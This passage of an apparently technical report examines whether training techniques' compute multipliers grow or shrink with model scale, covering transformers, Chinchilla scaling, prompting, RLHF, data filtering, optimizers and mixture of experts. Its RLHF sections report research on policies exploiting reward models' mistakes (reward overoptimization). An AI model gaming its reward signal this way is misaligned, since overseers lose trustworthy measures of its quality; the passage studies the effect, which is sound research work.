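The main objection to the growing gap is that the comparison may have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change the slopes. Researchers long considered SGD hopeless for transformers, until better settings closed most of the difference. Following earlier practice, Gundlach and colleagues also let the LSTM's error signal travel back through only 32 tokens, while the transformer could learn from all 128 tokens in a sequence. If longer connections matter more as loss falls, this limit would flatten the LSTM's curve. However, they did choose the better of two LSTM designs, since a two-layer version did worse at every size and had a shallower slope. A real difference in slope seems likely,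 but its size is much less certain than the fit's margin of error of 0.001 suggests.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

A gain can also grow with model size because the mistake it corrects wastes more compute at larger scales. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing training compute between parameters and text. For ten times the compute, the rule called for a model about 5.4 times larger but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. Their rule is known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained to test it. Later work traced the error in Kaplan's rule to the small size of his team's models and to how the team counted parameters and set the learning rate.

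Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of the mistake without training anything. They took DeepMind's fitted formula as the truth:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For each budget C, they inserted the N and D from Kaplan's rule to get a loss, then solved for the smallest budget that could reach the same loss with the best split. Dividing C by that smaller budget gives the multiplier for switching rules. Their formula gives these values:

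| Training compute (FLOP) | Multiplier for switching to Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6 |
| 10^18 | 1.1 |
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 |
| 10^24 | 18 |

The gap narrows and then widens because the two rules agree at about 10^19 FLOP. Kaplan's rule makes the model too small for its budget below that point and too large above it. At 10^24 FLOP, the rule gives a model of 1.2 trillion parameters, whereas the formula's best size is about 40 billion. A researcher who measured the multiplier at 10^16 and 10^18 FLOP would have seen it fall, and might have predicted that switching would never matter for large models.

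The gain does grow with compute, but the historical gain was probably smaller than the table implies, because the table assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly and many did not. For GPT-3's budget, the rule gives about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Under the same formula, following the rule would have taken about 11 times as much compute as necessary, while GPT-3's actual split took about 3 times as much. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate an even smaller gain, a factor of 1.6 for a model of PaLM's scale.

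### A total of 3,360

To compare their results with the historical estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extended their lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the budget of a typical notable model in 2023. This is nearly five orders of magnitude beyond their largest experiments. At that budget, they estimate a total gain over the LSTM of 3,360, made up of three factors:

- 352 for moving from LSTMs to transformers sized by Kaplan's rule
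- 3.7 for moving from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla scaling
- 2.6 for all the scale-invariant changes, including an assumed 2 for mixture of experts

The first two factors make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, the total gain might be only about 20-fold, which is less than the improvement in hardware over a decade. The estimate of 3,360 is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data and tokenizers could explain the gap, as could a small error in the exponents, because the total is very sensitive to them.

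The factor of 3.7 doesn't increase the total. In the experiments, both transformers already had a good split between parameters and text, and the published fits put the retro transformer's advantage over the LSTM at roughly 1,400 for this budget. The researchers divided that advantage into a part for the architecture and a part for the split. An error in the Kaplan calculation would therefore change the sizes of the two parts but leave the total of 3,360 almost unchanged, while an error in the LSTM's slope would change the total a great deal.

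The multiplier also depends on which model gets the 2023 budget. The figure of 1,400 means that an LSTM would need 1,400 times that budget to match a retro transformer trained with it. If the LSTM had the 2023 budget, the same fits imply that the transformer could match it with about 1/230 as much.

If the estimate is roughly right, much of what looks like steady progress in methods is the growing advantage of one invention. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, whose multiplier grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary transformers. Freezing compute would stop the multiplier over LSTMs from growing, even if researchers continued to use the newest methods. It would also make inventions like the transformer harder to find, because their advantage in a small test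 can be modest or even negative.

The assumed factor of 2 may itself be too low. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks but uses only a few for each token, which saves computation. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain from this design keeps growing with compute. One estimates a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at 10^20 FLOP. Both studies support growth in the multiplier, but they disagree too much to establish its rate, since the larger estimate is for the smaller compute budget. Gundlach and colleagues relied on comparisons that found a factor of 2 or less, and left a scaling study of their own to future work.

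### Prompting and post-training

Chain-of-thought prompting was the best-known early example of a gain that appears only in large models. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google reported that it helped models of around 100 billion parameters and did little for small ones, which wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. Their results for PaLM on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, allow a rough multiplier at two of the three sizes:

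| PaLM model | Score without | Score with | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4.9% | 4.1% | below 1 |
| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | above 8.7 |
| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | unknown (no larger PaLM exists) |

The bound of 8.7 is the size ratio between the two larger models, because the 62-billion-parameter model with the prompting beat the 540-billion-parameter model without it. The bound below 1 assumes that accuracy without the prompting rises with model size, and it depends on a difference of less than one percentage point near the bottom of the scale.

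Later results weaken the idea that the gain depends on size itself. When Davidson and colleagues repeated their estimate with newer models, they mostly got multipliers between 1.2 and 2. Small models can also do useful step-by-step reasoning once developers train them on worked solutions. DeepSeek's R1 release in 2025 included such a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The right training data could apparently supply what the early small models lacked.

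In December 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar experiment on alignment in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They wrote a prompt containing 14 conversations in which an assistant was helpful, honest and harmless, and gave it to models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They tested whether each model favored good answers to user requests over bad ones. Larger models did better even without the prompt, and the prompt helped them more. Training a model to imitate its own prompted behavior, so that it no longer needed the prompt, worked about as well. The prompt also made small models noticeably worse at writing code but did not harm large ones.

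The researchers reported accuracy instead of compute multipliers. If accuracy without the prompt rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute, a gain in accuracy that widens with model size means a growing multiplier. The trend is encouraging for alignment, but it comes from one family of models and one test. Fine-tuning soon replaced prompts of this kind. Within months, labelers in the InstructGPT study preferred the fine-tuned models to GPT-3 with a helpful prompt. After that, it mattered much less in practice whether the prompt's advantage would have kept growing.

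Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic then applied RLHF to models across the same range of sizes, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). RLHF lowered the small models' scores on many standard language benchmarks, an effect known as an alignment tax. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, it raised scores when the prompt contained no solved examples and left them about the same when it did. Unused ability would explain this pattern, since examples and RLHF could both be showing the model what the task is, in which case RLHF would add little when the prompt already has examples.

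The bonus was not general. InstructGPT, at sizes of up to 175 billion parameters, performed worse than its base model on reading comprehension and translation. In OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, and the version after RLHF averaged 74.0%, so this much more capable model had almost no tax or bonus on those exams. The early results are good evidence that the tax can disappear with scale, but not that the bonus keeps growing.

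Newer studies disagree on whether reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the main method behind reasoning models, improves larger base models more. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compares models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The larger ones learned faster and more stably and ended with higher success rates, and their lead grew during training. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) also reports that larger models learn more mathematics from the same compute and data, but that their efficiency approaches a limit as size increases. Because a high final score can simply reflect a better starting point, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) measures each model's improvement over its own base. It finds that a model with 4 billion parameters gained no more on the MATH benchmark than one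 with 1 billion. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to the smaller model's pretraining increased the gain much more than quadrupling its size did. None of these studies measures a compute multiplier, and a few extra points may be equivalent to more compute for a strong model than for a weak one. Forethought considers it likely that the gains from reinforcement learning grow with scale, partly because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reward its successes, but finds no conclusive evidence.

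### Filtering out unwanted knowledge

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning something, such as how to make a biological weapon, by removing the relevant text from its pretraining data. They aim for a multiplier far below 1 for the unwanted subject and close to 1 for everything else. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering has a much stronger effect on larger models.

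Researchers trained transformers with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A small classifier judged which tokens were medical. In one version, the model could read those tokens but was not trained to predict them. In another, the researchers replaced the tokens with a placeholder. They also tried the usual method, discarding whole documents. For each filtered model, they then estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally well on medical text. For the largest model, replacing tokens led to a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, meaning that an unfiltered model could match it with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Discarding documents led to a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both slowdowns increased with model size, which implies that the filtered models have a smaller scaling exponent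 on medical text.

Other tests support the loss measurements. After fine-tuning to answer questions, the 1.8-billion-parameter models trained with filtering scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores did not noticeably decline in subjects far from medicine, though token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology. On consumer health questions, the token-filtered models gave correct answers about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model.

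The exact figure of 7,000 may be unreliable. If training text grew in proportion to model size, as compute-optimal training roughly requires, the largest model in these experiments used about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. An unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the largest budget would therefore be smaller than any model in the series. Unless the researchers also trained smaller baselines, the figure comes from extending the baseline curve downward. The upward trend does not depend on that extrapolation, and other groups have found it too. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports that data filtering works better as models grow from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger models learned the excluded material less well, while their performance on the subjects that the researchers kept, including virology, held steady. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of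 Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The effect of filtering grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, explain the trend differently. They argue that the effect depends on how far a model has progressed on the rest of its training data, and that it is bigger in larger models because they progress further. To separate progress from size, they compared models with the same "background loss", the loss on text unrelated to the withheld skill. In one test, they kept only 10% of the training signal for replies to check in chess, and models learned to get out of check only after background loss had fallen by a further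 0.29 to 0.49. From 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters, this delay changed by at most 0.03 for each tenfold increase in size.

Their model of the effect is simple. If a developer keeps a fraction f of a skill's examples, the odds that the model gets a test position right are multiplied by

(f + τ)/(1 + τ)

where τ is how much the rest of the data teaches the skill, relative to the skill's own examples. In the chess models, τ fell from about 0.155 at a background loss of 2.8 to about 0.0145 at a loss of 1.85, with no trend in model size. With no examples at all (f = 0), the odds are therefore about 1/7 of the unfiltered model's at the higher loss and about 1/70 at the lower one. General text teaches the basics of a skill, but as models improve, the specific examples account for more and more of the difference.

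This explanation is compatible with a growing slowdown in compute, because even a constant delay in loss takes more compute to make up at lower losses. With a scaling exponent of 0.10, reducing the removable loss from 2.4 to 2.0 takes about 6 times as much compute, and reducing it from 1.0 to 0.6 takes about 165 times as much. But under this explanation, model size is not the cause. A small model trained long enough to reach the same background loss should show the same deficit, so a trend plotted against size could mislead anyone who changes how long the models train. The evidence is strongest for chess and recalling countries' capitals. For six other skills, the formula was off by 0.26 to 1.7 in log-odds unless the researchers fitted extra parameters.

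As models grow, the multiplier for learning a filtered subject during pretraining can move further in the developer's favor even as the compute needed to undo the filter shrinks relative to pretraining compute. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less fine-tuning on medical text, as a share of pretraining compute, to catch up with the unfiltered baseline. Marosi and Antal found the same tendency as models progressed. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on only 3% of the usual text about the programming language Rust later made up half of its deficit in predicting Rust terms. This took 2.1% of the tokens that an unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch. Rathi and Radford also warn that the pretraining trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a filtered subject from the few passages that the classifier misses or from material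 in a user's prompt.

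## The case that gains shrink with model size

Some techniques help small models a lot but large ones hardly at all. Such a technique may teach a small model what a larger one would have learned anyway. It may draw on a resource that does not grow with the model, such as a set of human labels, a reward model or a stronger model to imitate. Or its developers may have tuned it on small models and compared it with a badly tuned baseline. In that case, part of the gain was never real, and the rest depends on settings that stop working at larger sizes.

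Whether developers can restore the gain depends on why it shrank. They can correct bad settings, and they can sometimes collect more labels or train a better reward model. They can't restore the gain if it shrank because the larger model already has the ability that the training was meant to add.

### Techniques worth a fixed amount of compute

Suppose a technique does as much good as K extra FLOP of training, whatever the size of the model. A model trained with compute C then performs like an untreated model trained with C + K, so the multiplier is

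m(C) = (C + K)/C = 1 + K/C

If the multiplier is 10 at C0, then K is 9 × C0. With ten times the compute, the multiplier is 1.9, and with a hundred times the compute it is 1.09. The multiplier falls because the technique still saves the same amount of compute, K, while the training budget grows.

The gain from a limited supply of unusually good training text might shrink as models grow. At 20 tokens per parameter, 100 billion such tokens are enough for the whole training run of a 5-billion-parameter model, but only 1% of the run for a 500-billion-parameter model.

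The multiplier in this formula approaches 1 but never falls below it, whereas a technique that lowers the scaling exponent eventually does harm. The two patterns are easy to confuse at small scale. A researcher who tested at a tenth of C0 and at C0 would measure multipliers of 91 and 10. A straight line through those points on a log-log plot predicts 1.1 at 10 × C0 and 0.12 at 100 × C0, so the researcher would wrongly expect the technique to harm large models.

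Gains of this kind also add instead of multiplying. If two independent techniques are each worth 9 × C0 of extra compute, a model that uses both at C0 performs like a model with neither technique at 19 × C0. Multiplying the two 10× multipliers would give 100 × C0.

A commenter in an online forum discussion of effective compute argues that the gains from most multipliers shrink as models grow. In the commenter's view, many multipliers either rely on data that runs out or improve only particular abilities, which are not worth boosting separately in larger models. The commenter guesses that only modest gains, of around 1.5 times a year, still hold when extrapolated over many orders of magnitude. The pooled estimate of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues is a doubling every 7.5 months, or about three times a year. Over five years, the commenter's rate compounds to a factor of about 8, and the pooled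 estimate to a factor of 256.

The commenter offers no measurement to support the figure of 1.5, and makes exceptions for mixture-of-experts designs and for the changes that turned the GPT-3 transformer into the Llama 2 one. Gundlach and colleagues found nearly constant multipliers for most changes to the transformer in their experiments, which supports the second exception. The argument gives a good reason to check what each technique depends on, but it doesn't establish how many techniques have gains that shrink with model size.

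### Imitating a stronger model

A teacher model is the extreme case of a fixed resource. In 2023, Microsoft researchers introduced Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 5 million answers from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4, many with step-by-step explanations. On Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca scored 49.7%, compared with 23.3% for Vicuna, an earlier model of the same size trained on ChatGPT conversations. ChatGPT scored 48.9% and GPT-4 scored 67.4%.

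Suppose that imitation worked perfectly and brought every weaker student up to its teacher's level. If an untreated model needs compute T to reach that level, the multiplier is

m(C) = T/C

This falls in exact proportion to compute and reaches 1 when the student's base model is as good as the teacher. Beyond that point, copying the teacher would make the student worse. The table compares this case with the other two kinds of shrinking gain, starting from a multiplier of 10:

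| Effect of the technique | C0 | 10 × C0 | 100 × C0 | 10,000 × C0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the scaling exponent by 20% | 10 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Is worth a fixed amount of compute | 10 | 1.9 | 1.09 | 1.001 |
| Lifts every model to a fixed level | 10 | 1 | below 1 | below 1 |

Imitation can therefore have a very large multiplier for a small developer but no value for the developer of the strongest model, which has no stronger model to copy. It should be included in forecasts of how quickly others can catch up, but not in forecasts of the frontier.

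A student model can sometimes surpass its teacher, for instance if the developer trains it only on the teacher's answers that pass an independent check. The check adds information that the teacher lacked, and the quality of the check then limits the student's performance.

### Larger models with the same reward model

In RLHF, the policy (the model being trained) learns from a reward model's scores. These scores only approximate human judgment, so a policy trained on them for too long learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

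Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 comparisons labeled by this model, then optimized policies against the smaller models and used the large one to measure the true quality of the answers. True quality rose at first and then fell.

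Gao and colleagues tried two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, with the same small reward model. The larger policy gained less between its starting point and its peak. Both policies exploited the reward model to a similar degree: they peaked after moving about the same distance from their starting behavior, and the reward model's scores were too high by about the same amount for both. The most likely explanation for the smaller gain is that the larger policy already gave better answers at the start, which left less room for improvement. Gao and colleagues note that two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

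In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of model sizes, from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. They took GLM models already fine-tuned on good answers and trained each with the same method and the same 32-billion-parameter reward model. The average gain on tests of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science fell steadily as the trained model got larger, from 4.4% for the smallest to 1.9% for the largest.

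These are gains in score, not compute multipliers. If scores without RLHF rise by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute, the multiplier shrank. It stayed constant only if scores rise about 43% as steeply around the largest model as around the smallest (1.9/4.4). That could happen on a benchmark near its maximum score, but otherwise Hou and colleagues' results are good evidence that RLHF with a fixed reward model helps larger models less.

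This seems to contradict Anthropic's experiments in which RLHF helped larger models more. One difference is that the Anthropic team enlarged the reward model along with the policy, as Gao and colleagues point out.

### Optimizer speedups

Optimizers show how much a multiplier can depend on tuning. Many papers had claimed that new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, by Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford, tested ten of them against AdamW on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the standard 20 tokens per parameter.

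The researchers tuned each optimizer separately. At six combinations of model size and training length, they varied one setting at a time, repeating until no change helped. They then retuned the most sensitive settings at six more combinations. They measured speedups in training tokens, using a curve fitted to AdamW's loss at each model size.

None of the other optimizers trained models more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The speedup from the best ones, including Muon, fell from about 1.4 times at 130 million parameters to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, the advantage no longer showed in benchmark scores, with the AdamW model averaging 67.2 over ten tests and the Muon model 67.0.

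Weak baselines explain much of the gap between these results and the earlier claims. Many of the earlier papers took their AdamW settings from GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. A rival optimizer that was twice as fast as untuned AdamW would have had no real advantage over the tuned version.

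Comparing models partway through training is another source of error. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of a run. As it falls, the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times, so a large lead in the middle of a run may disappear by the end.

At the same number of tokens per parameter, the larger model uses about 85 times as much compute. If Muon saved a fixed amount of compute, its multiplier would therefore have fallen from 1.4 to about 1.005, not 1.1. The slower decline could reflect a scaling exponent about 5% below AdamW's, or settings that suit Muon less and less well as the model grows.

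Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found evidence for the second explanation. They tuned Muon and two related optimizers, SOAP and Shampoo, on a 190-million-parameter model, then trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. In one set of runs they left the settings unchanged, and the speedup over AdamW quickly disappeared. In another, they adjusted the learning rate by a rule derived from theory and made weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters toward zero) inversely proportional to the model's width. All three optimizers then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at every size.

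When Qiu and colleagues scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, the speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1. They also checked their own rule by doubling and halving the settings for the larger models, and none of these changes improved the results. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in compute, so a tuning flaw that raises loss by 2% can erase a speedup of 1.4.

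This may explain the decline that Wen and colleagues measured. They concluded from their smaller models that only Muon's learning rate had to change with scale, so they did not adjust its weight decay. They predicted the settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models from the smaller ones, and checked such a prediction with a full search only for AdamW. But the two studies also used different data, batch sizes and training lengths, and neither trained a model larger than 1.4 billion parameters.

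Later work mostly supports the view that the gain can persist as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again finds a speedup of only about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. A version that keeps the size of the weights fixed instead of using weight decay is 20–30% faster than AdamW, and its lead grows with the length of training. At 8 billion parameters, its loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's, whereas the first study had predicted that ordinary Muon would be slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion. The 8-billion comparison is a single pair of runs with settings chosen by hand, so it doesn't give a reliable multiplier, but it shows that the prediction doesn't apply to every form of Muon.

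Tuning errors can also hide a gain that grows with model size. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) tests a variant of Muon with a different weight-decay rule, which appeared to have a compute multiplier of 1.52 at the recommended settings. Tuning both versions removed most of that gain, because the recommended product of learning rate and weight decay was far too high for ordinary Muon. However, the share of the gain that survived tuning increased with model size. The best product for ordinary Muon also rose, from 0.19 to 0.33 of the recommended value, so baseline settings tuned on a small model would suit larger models progressively less well and make the variant look better.

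Even a correct multiplier may leave out some of the computation or time that training takes. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares Muon and AdamW on image-generation models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Measured by training steps, Muon kept its lead at every size. But each Muon step takes more computation and more communication between chips, and AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time. The speedups reported by Qiu and colleagues also exclude the optimizer's own arithmetic.

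Total compute may not be enough to determine the speedup. Wen and colleagues found that it fell with model size but rose with the amount of training text. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) points out that a curve fitted to compute alone merges these two variables. Such a curve could show a steady multiplier when model size and training data grow together, but miss a decline when models grow faster than their data.

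### The dispute over mixture of experts

Mixture-of-experts models went through a similar reversal. In 2022, Aidan Clark and colleagues at DeepMind compared them with ordinary models of 15 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using up to 512 experts. They described the loss L with the formula

log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

where N is the size of the ordinary model and E is the number of experts. Adding experts changes the log of the loss at a rate of b + c log N. In their fits, b was negative and c was positive, so experts helped small models most and stopped helping at N = exp(−b/c). For the best of their three methods of assigning tokens to experts, that point was around 900 billion parameters.

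In 2024, Jakub Krajewski and colleagues traced the decline to two choices in the design of Clark's experiments. Clark's team had trained every model on 130 billion tokens, which is about 8,700 tokens per parameter for the smallest model but only 100 for the largest. A model with many experts has more parameters to train, so it needs more text to show its full advantage, and a fixed amount of text limits it more as it grows. Clark's team had also made each expert as large as the layer it replaced, although several smaller experts can work better.

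When Krajewski's team varied both the length of training and the size of the experts, the gain grew with scale. They estimated a multiplier of 20 at 10^20 FLOP and more than 40 at 10^25 FLOP. The second figure extrapolates far beyond their experiments, and other researchers have found much smaller gains. Still, most developers of large models have since adopted the design. They would have had little reason to do so if the gain had kept shrinking as the first formula predicted.

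The original measurements correctly showed the gain shrinking with model size when the amount of text was fixed and the experts were large. It would be a mistake to treat this as a general property of mixture-of-experts models, because a developer of a larger model would also use more text. However, the commenter quoted above notes that these models use data less efficiently, which weakens techniques that depend on a small supply of excellent text.

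### Scaling the labels and the reward model

Could developers rescue the gains from RLHF in the same way, by enlarging the reward model or collecting more labels as the policy grows? In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a larger reward model did raise the limit. They also tested a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes many answers and the reward model picks the best. If d measures how far this selection moves the policy from its starting behavior, the true gain in quality follows

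R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β measures how quickly the reward model's mistakes reduce it. The gain peaks at α²/(4β), so halving β doubles the peak if α stays the same. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

Hou and colleagues also found that a larger reward model helped. With the 9-billion-parameter policy and four sampled answers per question, the average score over five benchmarks rose from 50.7 to 52.3 with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and to 53.5 with a 32-billion-parameter one. On a test of general alignment with user preferences, however, the smaller reward model did better, possibly because the larger one had learned the noise in the human labels. Even with a 200-billion-parameter reward model, the gain from RLHF fell as the policy grew. But the researchers held each reward model fixed while they enlarged the policy, so they did not test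 what happens when the two grow together.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) varied the sizes of both the policy and the reward model in a study of creative writing. The reward models were language models that read two stories and chose the better one. A separate model with 32 billion parameters rated the results on a scale like the one used in chess. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, enlarging the reward model from 4 to 8 to 14 billion raised the rating from 1467 to 1513 to 1630, so the policy still benefited from a reward model much larger than itself.

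Keeping the judge at 4 billion parameters did more damage when it reasoned before answering. With that judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 training steps and then declined, while the 4-billion-parameter policy kept improving until about step 320. When the judge answered immediately, larger policies achieved higher ratings. Raychev and colleagues report the ratings of the trained policies, not their improvement over the untrained ones, so we can't tell from the study whether the gain shrinks. The ratings are also a doubtful measure of good writing, since 94% of the stories in one of the highly rated runs had the same opening line.

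A more accurate judge is also not always a better one to train against. In the same study, a judge that agreed with the reference model on 82.3% of story pairs produced a weaker policy than an earlier version that agreed on 79.2%. Developers who enlarge the reward model until it scores well on a fixed test may therefore gain less than they expect.

More labels help too, but with steeply diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that the gain grows roughly as

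√min(log M, B)

where M is the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model and B is how far the policy may move from its starting behavior. Once the labels are the limiting factor, more optimization achieves nothing. Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 10%. Taken literally, doubling it would require 10^20 comparisons.

Developers can get more from their labels by choosing carefully what to label. Hou and colleagues found that a reward model for mathematics improved more when they added new questions than when they added more solutions to the same ones. Labeling the policy's latest answers also helps, because it corrects the reward model's mistakes that the policy has learned to exploit. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the training into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds an amount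 proportional to log k, so going from 1 round to 10 adds as much as going from 10 to 100. Adding training questions for the policy itself may not help. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that raising the share of newly collected data from 10% to 20% or 50% made the results worse.

Under the fixed-compute formula, a resource's multiplier stays at 10 only if K grows in proportion to C. If K grew only with the square root of C, the multiplier would fall to 3.8 at ten times the compute and 1.9 at a hundred times. Human labels are unlikely to keep up, since even a tenfold increase in their number helps so little. Judgments from AI models are cheap enough for their number to grow with the training budget, but their value depends on the quality of the judge, so developers would also have to keep improving the judge.

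## How floors, ceilings and flat baselines distort the multiplier

Many of the results in the last two sections are gains in test points. In Anthropic's early experiments, a helpful prompt added more accuracy for larger models, while in the GLM experiments, RLHF added less for larger models. Either trend could come from the technique or from the test itself, since points are harder to gain near the ends of a scale that runs from 0% to 100%.

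Flat stretches of the baseline curve make a compute multiplier much harder to measure, though they don't change its true value, which stays the same however one rescales the score. If the curve stays flat, there may be no multiplier to measure.

### Why rescaling a score leaves the multiplier alone

Suppose the untreated models' score rises with compute as f(C), and a treated model scores p*. The matching compute C′ is the solution of

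f(C′) = p*

If we convert every score with a function g that preserves order, the better of two scores is still the better one. The equation becomes g(f(C′)) = g(p*), which has the same solution. On a graph, g stretches or squeezes only the vertical axis, so it doesn't change the multiplier, which is a horizontal distance.

The gain in points is a vertical distance, so it does change. A common rescaling replaces the success rate p with its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and about 3 at 95%, and has no upper or lower limit. Take a test on which the untreated models' log-odds rise by one for every tenfold increase in compute, and a technique with a multiplier of 10 at every scale:

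| Untreated score | Treated score | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 4.7% | 2.9 | 1 | 10 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 | 1 | 10 |
| 95.3% | 98.2% | 2.9 | 1 | 10 |

A researcher who tested only the weakest and middle models would conclude that the technique helps larger models more, but testing only the middle and strongest models would suggest the opposite.

Psychologists have long faced the same problem. Loftus (1978) argued in *On interpretation of interactions* that a response probability is only interesting for what it reflects about an underlying quantity, such as the strength of a memory. Conclusions therefore require a stated mapping from the probability to that quantity. This matters most for interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Some order-preserving rescaling can remove an interaction if the effect only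 differs in size, but not if it changes direction. *The monotonic linear model* (2024) is about testing whether an interaction can be removed in this way.

If a technique raises the scores of both a small and a large model, and the large model scores higher both with and without it, then some order-preserving rescaling of the scores makes the two gains equal. The claim that the technique helps large models more therefore depends on the chosen scale. But if the technique harms the small model and helps the large one, as RLHF did on many of Anthropic's early benchmarks, no such rescaling can make the two effects equal. The PaLM results for chain-of-thought prompting also show this pattern, but only barely.

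The multiplier meets Loftus's requirement because it maps each score to the amount of compute at which the untreated models reach it. If the true multiplier changes with model scale, the use of percentage scores can't be the reason.

The choice of test can still explain why a multiplier changes, because switching to a different score can change which model ranks higher, while rescaling the same score cannot. Suppose a test has two questions. Model A gives each correct answer a probability of 50%, and model B gives them 90% and 20%. B has the higher average probability, at 55%, but A has the higher average log-probability, at −0.69 compared with −0.86. If A is an untreated model and B is the same model after treatment, the multiplier is above 1 when measured by average probability and below 1 when measured by average log-probability. How a multiplier changes therefore depends on the technique,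 the baseline and the test together.

### Small errors on a flat curve

To convert a score into compute, a researcher divides by the slope of the baseline curve. An error in the score therefore becomes

error in log10(m) ≈ (error in score) / (points gained per tenfold increase in compute)

With the log-odds curve above, the slope at 50% is 25 points per order of magnitude. At 95% it is less than 5. The table shows how far the multiplier is off if the treated model's score is wrong by 2 points:

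| True score | Score 2 points too low | Score 2 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2-fold too low | 1.2-fold too high |
| 80% | 1.3-fold too low | 1.3-fold too high |
| 90% | 1.6-fold too low | 1.8-fold too high |
| 95% | 2.3-fold too low | 3.4-fold too high |
| 98% | 5.2-fold too low | infinite |

The same errors appear in mirror image near the floor. They also get larger if the score rises more slowly with compute. If log-odds rose by only half a unit per order of magnitude of compute, every factor in the table would be squared, and the 3.4 would become nearly 12.

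Random error from a limited number of questions distorts the multiplier less than the table suggests, because it shrinks near the ends of the scale. On 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.6 points at 50% and 0.7 at 95%. An error of that size changes the multiplier by a factor of about 1.16 at 50% and 1.4 at 95%. Other errors may not shrink. For example, the grading program might reject some correct answers from treated models because they use a different format.

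An error of this kind can make a constant multiplier appear to shrink as models get stronger. Suppose the grader scores every treated model 2 points too low. For the technique with a multiplier of 10, the measured multiplier is then 7.9 on the model that scores 50% untreated, but only 1.7 on the one that scores 95.3%.

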